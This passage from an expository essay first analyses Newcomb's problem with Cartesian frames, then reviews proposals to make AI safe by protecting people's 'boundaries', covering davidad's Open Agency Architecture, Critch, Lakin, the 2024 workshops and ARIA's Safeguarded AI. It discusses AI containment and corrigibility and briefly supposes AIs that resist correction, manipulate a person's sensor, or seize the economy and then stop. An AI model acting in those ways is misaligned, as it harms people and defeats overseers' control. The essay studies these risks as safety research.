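We derived the following analysis of a perfect predictor from the definition of a frame. If the predictor is never wrong, the agent can't take only the opaque box and find it empty, or take both boxes and find the opaque one full. Two of the four cells therefore describe impossible worlds. A frame must have a world in every cell, so we can't leave them blank. We also can't delete them with the operations for redrawing a frame. Committing removes a row and assuming removes a column, but the impossible cells are on a diagonal, so either operation would also remove a possible world.

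One option is to leave the impossible worlds in the matrix. The agent then controls how many boxes it takes but not what is in them, and taking both is better by $1,000 in each column. The argument for taking both depends on comparing outcomes, two of which never happen.

The other option is to allow only the two possible worlds. The row for taking one box can then contain only the world in which the agent takes one box and it is full. The row for taking both can contain only the world in which the opaque box is empty. All columns are therefore identical, and removing the duplicates leaves a single environment:

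| | The only environment |
|---|---|
| Take one box | Full, $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Empty, $1,000 |

In this frame, the agent controls the contents of the box, even though the predictor filled it earlier, and the environment has no influence on anything. A factored set gives the same result, since Garrabrant proves that a set with a prime number of members, such as two, can't be split into smaller factors. In the interview, Garrabrant says that with a perfect predictor, a single variable, what the agent does, determines both what goes in the box and which boxes the agent takes.

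Both frames come from the same four worlds. Instead of the contents of the box, we could make the accuracy of the prediction the environment:

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Now the impossible worlds are all in one column, so assuming that the prediction is right leaves a frame with a single environment. A perfect predictor is easy to describe once we have chosen accuracy as a factor, but the theory of frames gives no reason to choose it.

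Making the predictor fallible doesn't help with that choice. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2009) notes that the philosopher Robert Nozick's version requires only a highly accurate predictor, partly to avoid any suggestion that the choice causes the earlier prediction. All four worlds are then possible, and both four-cell tables are strict factorizations. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whatever the agent does. If we attach that probability to the columns of the second table, taking one box is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000. But if we attach any fixed probabilities to the columns of the first table, taking both is still worth $1,000 more. The paper argues that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant to the paradox, and the tables support this, since the better choice still depends on which table we use when the accuracy is 99%.

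*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) gives an argument for treating the predictor's accuracy as fixed. If the predictor works by modelling the agent, the prediction and the choice are like the outputs of two calculators given the same sum. They must logically agree unless one is wrong, and neither has to cause the other. An imperfect model weakens this connection but doesn't remove it.

The argument is much less persuasive for a predictor that uses only statistics about people like the agent. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) draws a causal diagram of the problem with no arrow from the act to the prediction, because the prediction comes first. It then considers whether the prediction is affected by the agent's decision theory, the rule the agent uses to choose. If it is, the predictor can adapt when somebody intervenes on the agent from outside. If the predictor relies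 only on facts such as age, sex and education, its predictions may stop being accurate. This gives us an experimental reason to choose one table over the other, and the choice could differ for two predictors with identical track records. If the predictions stay accurate when we change how the agent decides, accuracy belongs in the environment; otherwise, the contents of the box belong there.

A perfect predictor also limits what the agent can observe. In the frame with a single environment, the agent controls whether the opaque box is full, and no agent can both control and observe the same fact. So it can't look into the box and then choose freely. If it could, one of its options would be to take both boxes if the opaque one is full and only the opaque one if it is empty. This policy would make any prediction wrong, so no possible world could go in that option's row. Garrabrant makes a related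 point to Filan about an agent that simulates its own predictor. The agent could do the opposite of any prediction it saw, so the simulation has to leave something out.

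## Boundaries in AI safety proposals

Researchers in AI alignment usually want an AI to act according to human values, which nobody has written down in full. Some have proposed a smaller requirement, that an AI must not violate the boundaries of people and perhaps of other living things. Murder violates the boundary of a person's body, and taking control of someone's mind violates a boundary around their thoughts. If researchers could define these boundaries mathematically, engineers could check an AI's plans against the definition without first settling what a good life is.

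### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

Boundaries became part of a complete plan for AI safety in 2022, when David Dalrymple (davidad) published *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. Under this plan, people and AI assistants would write a formal model of the world that people can understand, and the people would use the model to state what must not happen. An AI would search for a policy, and a program would try to prove that the policy probably meets those requirements. Any single model will be wrong somewhere, so the proof would have to hold for a set of models that hopefully includes one close to reality. People would deploy the policy only after such a proof, and only for a limited time, perhaps decades.

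The plan needs a list of things that must not happen. The deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means to do with duties and prohibitions) is that there is a set of features of possible histories, all of which humans can understand, such that keeping every feature near zero is feasible and would make humanity very likely to survive. davidad was optimistic about this largely because of Critch's and Garrabrant's work, since the features could measure boundary violations. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes his view that defending existing beings' boundaries is a goal "nowhere near as ambitious or idiosyncratic" as human values.

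Chris Lakin, who later organized two workshops on the subject, developed a simpler version. *Safety first* argues that safety requires only that actively harmful outcomes don't occur, which is hopefully easier than full alignment. In *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*, Lakin adds that a person whose boundary is intact is safe and controls what is inside it, but may still not get what they want from the world. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023) defines a violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket. In a comment on *Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality*, another of Lakin's summaries, davidad called the idea "my current best hope for deontic sufficiency".

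### The problems Critch hoped to solve

Critch's aims were broader. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* lists eight problems that a better definition of boundaries might help with:

- containment, or restricting an AI to certain output channels;
- corrigibility, or building an AI that cooperates when its creators try to correct it;
- mild optimization, or stopping an AI from pursuing a goal further than necessary;
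- impact regularization, or penalizing harmful side effects;
- counterfactuals, or defining what would have happened if an AI had chosen differently;
- mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that pursue goals of their own;
- preference plasticity, the fact that people's preferences can change;
- consequentialism, because an AI that reasons about consequences will often have grounds to resist correction and containment.

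Containment is the most direct application, since infiltration and exfiltration could measure leaks into and out of the AI's box. Critch also suggests that many attempts at impact regularization, which tries to minimize side effects, would be more specific if they required the AI to respect boundaries. For example, melting an ice cube and crushing a frog both change the world, but only the frog has a boundary in Critch's sense.

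A definition of human boundaries would solve only part of the corrigibility problem. Critch wants the AI not to interfere with a person's perceptions, actions or thoughts in ways that make them less able to decide on a correction. That protects the person's decision, but it doesn't make the AI accept the correction. To correct the AI, people have to cross its boundary.

In discussing counterfactuals, Critch considers functional decision theory, in which an agent identifies itself with every part of the world that runs the same function it does. Critch notes that this moves the question of where to draw the boundary from physical space to a space of algorithms, but does not answer it.

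Critch thinks boundaries are more fundamental than preferences because anyone can check them using mutual information and causation, whereas preferences are harder to observe. Critch therefore expects that very different parties can agree to respect boundaries, and speculates that there is a theorem to this effect. One example of a norm for respecting boundaries comes from the Belmont Report, a set of American principles for research on human subjects, which requires scientists to respect people's autonomy. The argument is weaker than it looks because observers must agree on the variables and the length of a time step before they can agree on the amount of mutual information.

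### Finding boundaries and measuring violations

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) divides plans like davidad's into a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that provides a proof. To write the specification in terms of boundaries, we need to locate them in the world model, measure violations, allow for consent, and decide whose boundaries count.

Lakin suggests locating boundaries by causal discovery, working out from data what affects what. Lakin asked a researcher in the field whether this could find agents in the real world, and remembers the answer as roughly "yeah possibly". The programs by Zarncke and by Beck and Ramstead have so far found boundaries only in simulations.

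In the dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), davidad relies more on people, who would help decide what entities the world model contains and could mark the boundaries on it afterwards. He also considers building boundaries into the modelling language, so that an AI is more likely to represent people as distinct things. Either way, he says Critch's single clock for the whole world would have to be dropped, and he would prefer to order events only by which ones can affect which others.

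For this step, Markov blankets supply candidates that data can rule out. Frames supply nothing, because they don't locate anyone.

Lakin measures boundary violations by infiltration. In a reply to Lakin's post, davidad proposes a different measure, based on a simplified causal model of the person in which the outside can affect the inside only through the usual channels. An action violates the boundary if it makes this model's predictions worse relative to those of the best model that has the same parts but allows any links between them.

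If we measure prediction error by Kullback–Leibler divergence and apply this to Critch's decision rule, the gap between the two models is infiltration plus D, the error from the rule no longer fitting how the person responds. davidad's measure can therefore detect some harms that come through the proper channels, such as his example of a sound that damages the listener.

A commenter had asked about a series of cases, and davidad gave these verdicts:

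| Action | Is it a violation? |
|---|---|
| Distracting someone by speaking | Probably not |
| Destroying all their food sources | Almost surely not |
| Not sharing a cure when they are dying | Definitely not |
| Enclosing their house in concrete with them inside | Probably |
| Offering a bad trade that an ad has led them to accept | Definitely not |
| Showing them the ad | Maybe |

In the most revealing case, the concrete, infiltration would be zero because the prisoner learns about the walls by seeing and touching them. davidad still counts it as a violation because his model assumes that people can usually walk to the next street. He adds that more concrete would make no difference to someone already imprisoned. His verdict depends on what the person can still control, which is what a Cartesian frame describes.

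### Stating the requirement in a frame

Lakin also describes a boundary in terms of abilities. A person has a unique ability to observe some things, such as their own experience, and to control other things, such as their own actions. Lakin compares these abilities to permission to read and write a computer file.

This suggests requiring that, whatever the AI does, a person can still control and observe everything they could have if it had done nothing. We can state this requirement in a Cartesian frame. It is an inference from Garrabrant's definitions, and davidad, Lakin and Critch do not propose it. The baseline has to be the AI doing nothing, rather than what the person could control and observe earlier, because people lose control of facts whenever they make a choice.

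Taken literally, the requirement fails in two ways. If the frame includes even one disaster that the person can't prevent, such as Garrabrant's meteor, the person controls nothing, so the AI can't take any control away. The requirement can also forbid helping someone. A patient too ill to do anything has only one option, and so trivially "observes" every fact under Garrabrant's definition. A cure that gave the patient more options would remove some of these observations and so violate the requirement.

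A better version lists the facts that matter to the person, such as "I am alive" and "my umbrella matches the weather", and requires that they can still ensure every fact on the list that they could have ensured if the AI had done nothing. This also covers useful observation, because someone who can no longer see the weather can no longer ensure that the umbrella matches it. To deal with the meteor, we can add "unless a meteor strikes" to each fact.

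Without a list of abilities to protect, the AI could never move a robot arm that would otherwise have stayed still. The person could have "ensured" that the arm stayed still by doing anything at all, so moving it would count as taking away an ability. We can therefore use frames to determine whether a person has lost an ability, but not which abilities to protect or how serious a partial loss is.

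### Surgery, cancer and persuasion

davidad illustrates a gap in his own proposal with the example of a surgeon cutting through a patient's skin to remove a tumour. An overzealous AI that protected everyone's boundaries would stop the surgeon even if the patient had consented. Infiltration doesn't distinguish surgery with consent from surgery without it, because the blade directly changes the inside of the body in both cases.

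On Critch's account, the operation isn't a violation if the patient's own decision rule allows it, as with the paramecia that exchange DNA. A full theory would include "boundary protocols", rules for when and how one agent may cross another's boundary. davidad thinks such protocols would be strictly better than his own version if they worked, but he doesn't see how to work out the mathematics.

The frame test handles an ordinary operation well. Each column below is a separate frame with a single environment:

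| Patient's choice | Surgeon follows the patient's decision | AI blocks every operation | Surgeon ignores refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Operation | No operation | Operation |
| Refuse | No operation | No operation | Operation |

In the first frame, the patient can ensure that the operation happens and can ensure that it doesn't. The overzealous AI takes away the patient's ability to ensure that it happens, and the surgeon who ignores refusals takes away the ability to prevent it, so the test correctly classifies both as violations. We don't need a separate rule for consent, because consent is one of the patient's options.

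The test does much worse when the patient is unconscious after an accident. This patient has only one option and would have had no operation if the AI had done nothing. If "no operation" is on the list of protected facts, the test forbids emergency surgery, and if it isn't, the test allows operations that the patient would have refused. Critch's account has the same gap, because an unconscious person can't decide to open their boundary. Hospitals handle such cases with rules about presumed consent, and an AI would need similar rules.

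Preserving a person's boundary doesn't prevent cancer, because cancer arises inside it. In an explanation of davidad's plan quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, Charbel-Raphaël and Gabin accept that the plan probably couldn't be used to stop people dying of cancer, because reaching inside to treat it would conflict with preserving the boundary. They expect the plan to work for violence and pandemics. Unlike that plan, the frame test allows an AI to offer treatment, because the patient can still ensure that they go untreated. But it doesn't require the AI to offer treatment, since doing nothing always passes.

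Persuasion is the hardest case, because it uses the channels that a boundary is supposed to have. Suppose an AI takes over the umbrella agent's sensor and makes it always read "dry". The memory still copies the sensor with the usual 10% error, so infiltration is zero, but the agent now takes its umbrella on 18% of wet days instead of 75.6%. A commenter on Lakin's 2023 post objected that it doesn't help much to know that an attacker can reach you only through your senses.

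The frame test detects this deception only if the agent's sensor was perfect. An agent with a fallible sensor could never ensure that its umbrella matched the weather, so according to the test it has lost nothing. The test does even worse with honest but overwhelming persuasion. A person whom an AI has persuaded never to carry an umbrella still has the option of taking one, and a frame contains no information about which options people are likely to choose.

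davidad calls psychological harm a "weak point" of the approach. His measure would detect a message unlike anything people normally encounter, because his model would mispredict their response, but it would miss familiar kinds of manipulation, and he considers existing advertising "already pretty bad". One of his suggestions is to forbid autonomous superhuman AIs to communicate with people at all, with weaker AIs rejecting any action that carries a meaningful message. This might work for an AI that runs a power station, but it would rule out an AI that gives advice.

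### Whose boundaries count

Lakin and davidad both mainly want to protect humans, and to some degree animals, plants, nations and institutions. A definition based on Markov blankets doesn't single these out. In the discussion of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*, someone points out that many Markov blankets exist that people don't value. Another participant replies that each blanket should have a weight, with individual humans getting most of the total. The same participant adds that friendships, families and companies also have boundaries worth protecting. Nobody in the discussion proposes a formula for the weights.

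It is also unclear which crossings to prevent. One commenter notes that cells often let viruses in through their membranes, much as they take in nutrients, and doubts that we can distinguish infection from feeding without referring to the cell's preferences. If we can't, boundaries are less independent of preferences than Critch hopes. Critch's requirement that a living system's decisions maintain its boundary may help, since an infection often destroys the cell and a nutrient doesn't. But then whether to prevent a crossing depends on what happens after it.

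Boundaries also appear and disappear gradually. Commenters on Critch's and davidad's posts ask when a baby gets its own boundary, what happens to the boundary of someone who is slowly dying, and how much alcohol one person can serve another before it becomes a violation. For property and local government, one suggests using the boundaries that the law already protects. This is sensible and would make such a system easier to introduce, but the system would then be enforcing boundaries that people had already chosen through law and custom, not ones derived from the mathematics.

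Cartesian frames don't determine which beings to protect either, because every possible agent has a frame. Under both definitions, someone has to supply a list of protected beings. The list is much shorter than a full account of human values, so the original motivation for the proposal still holds, but choosing who belongs on the list is still a moral judgement.

### Whether a list of prohibitions is enough

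Some critics doubt that any finite set of rules could keep people safe. One of them imagines an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops. Everyone starves, although the AI hasn't crossed anyone's boundary. Lakin replies that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. This reply works only if the AI made such a promise and the definition of a boundary covers promises. The frame test also fails to detect the harm if we apply it when the AI stops, because stopping counts as doing nothing. To detect it, we would have to compare the outcome with a world where the AI never took over the economy.

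davidad has a better reply, which is that he never intended prohibitions to be the whole specification. He would add a small number of positive goals, such as clean water, food and a breathable atmosphere. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* likewise asks for a minimum of good things, for example that everyone has the resources to keep up their previous standard of living. This deals with the starvation case, at the cost of a longer list.

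Another commenter on Lakin's post argues that an AI could hurt someone without crossing his boundary. In the commenter's example, an AI hurts a man named Steve by creating and tormenting minds that he cares about, without telling him. We could add a rule against this, but the commenter argues that a clever AI that wanted to hurt Steve would find gaps that no human had thought of. This is a strong objection to relying on boundaries to restrain a hostile superintelligence. It matters less for an AI that might hurt people only by accident, and the commenter accepts that boundaries could be useful in that case.

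A third critic argues that any boundary will be too narrow or too wide. If it is narrow, there will be easy ways to torture or destroy someone without crossing it. If it is wide enough to rule these out, people will cross one another's boundaries constantly, and a theory of implied consent, rather than the boundary, will have to determine which crossings are acceptable. Someone replied, correctly, that the critic hadn't shown this for every possible definition, but the three test cases fit the pattern. Infiltration is narrow and misses imprisonment and persuasion, while a frame without a list of protected facts is so wide that it forbids the AI from moving its arm.

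Defending boundaries can also conflict with not violating them. On davidad's measure, an AI that fails to prevent a murder has not violated any boundary. But *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* quotes him arguing for a "night watchman" that can credibly threaten force to defend people's boundaries, including those of aggressors. Such an AI might have to cross one boundary to protect several others. Lakin considers a rule of minimizing the net number of violations but dislikes how close it comes to utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the best total outcome.

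### The workshops and Safeguarded AI

Lakin's first workshop, on the concepts, ran from 10 to 12 February 2024. According to Lakin, the participants included davidad, Critch, Garrabrant, Demski and Jeff Beck, so most of the people behind the competing definitions attended. A five-day workshop on the mathematics followed in April, with many category theorists, who study how mathematical structures relate to one another.

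A participant's account of the April workshop, Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries*, describes how far the group was from a common definition. After a talk by Nathaniel Virgo, several participants went through its key terms and found that each of them had been translating the talk into a different mathematical framework. They had come to discuss "boundary" and "boundary violation" but were still trying to agree on what "system" and "dynamics" meant. The account recommends that organizers of later workshops define such terms in advance.

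It also proposes a vocabulary taken from David Jaz Myers's double categorical systems theory. An interface is a type, each system has an interface, and an interaction is a rule for combining systems through their interfaces into a larger one. This is helpful for building models out of parts, but it assumes that the systems' interfaces are already given. The account lists "part of the system" among the ideas still to be defined, and we need that idea to find a boundary.

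Meanwhile, davidad had become a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out a programme to develop AI with mathematical guarantees of safety. It kept the world model, the specification and the proof from his earlier plan, which he now described as largely outdated. But its example of a safety specification doesn't mention boundaries. In words, it is

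Pr(someone is harmed if the AI acts, and would not have been if it did nothing) < 1/10,000

davidad's account of boundary violations uses the same comparison with doing nothing. However, the users of each application would have to define "harmed". This suits the programme's early examples, such as balancing an electricity grid, where engineers can list the dangerous outcomes without a general theory of persons. Boundaries appear in *Programme Discussion Report* (Dalrymple, 2024) only as the interfaces between parts of a model.

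The programme has since moved further from the original idea. ARIA dropped the planned machine-learning work in 2025 because davidad expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon by default. He then became a technical adviser, and ARIA appointed Nora Ammann as programme director. Ammann's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves £18 million into tools for modelling and verification and makes cybersecurity the first application. It still gives an example of a specification that limits harm relative to doing nothing, but it doesn't propose protecting people's boundaries. Myers's theory remains one of the programme's active projects.

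Cybersecurity does involve boundaries of a kind. Lakin's compilation includes the work of Mark Miller, who designs systems in which a program can read or change something only if it has been given permission. Ammann cites seL4, the formally verified core of an operating system, which withstood expert attacks on real systems that used it, including a helicopter. Engineers can make such guarantees because they decide where the boundary goes and what may cross it, then build the system to match. Nobody designed people this way, so a specification for protecting them has to start by finding the boundary.

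None of these proposals or programme documents describes a deployed AI system, or a safety test of one, that uses a Markov blanket or a Cartesian frame to protect people. As of 2026, alignment researchers still discuss boundary protection only as an idea, and they have no agreed way to measure a boundary violation and no mathematical account of consent.
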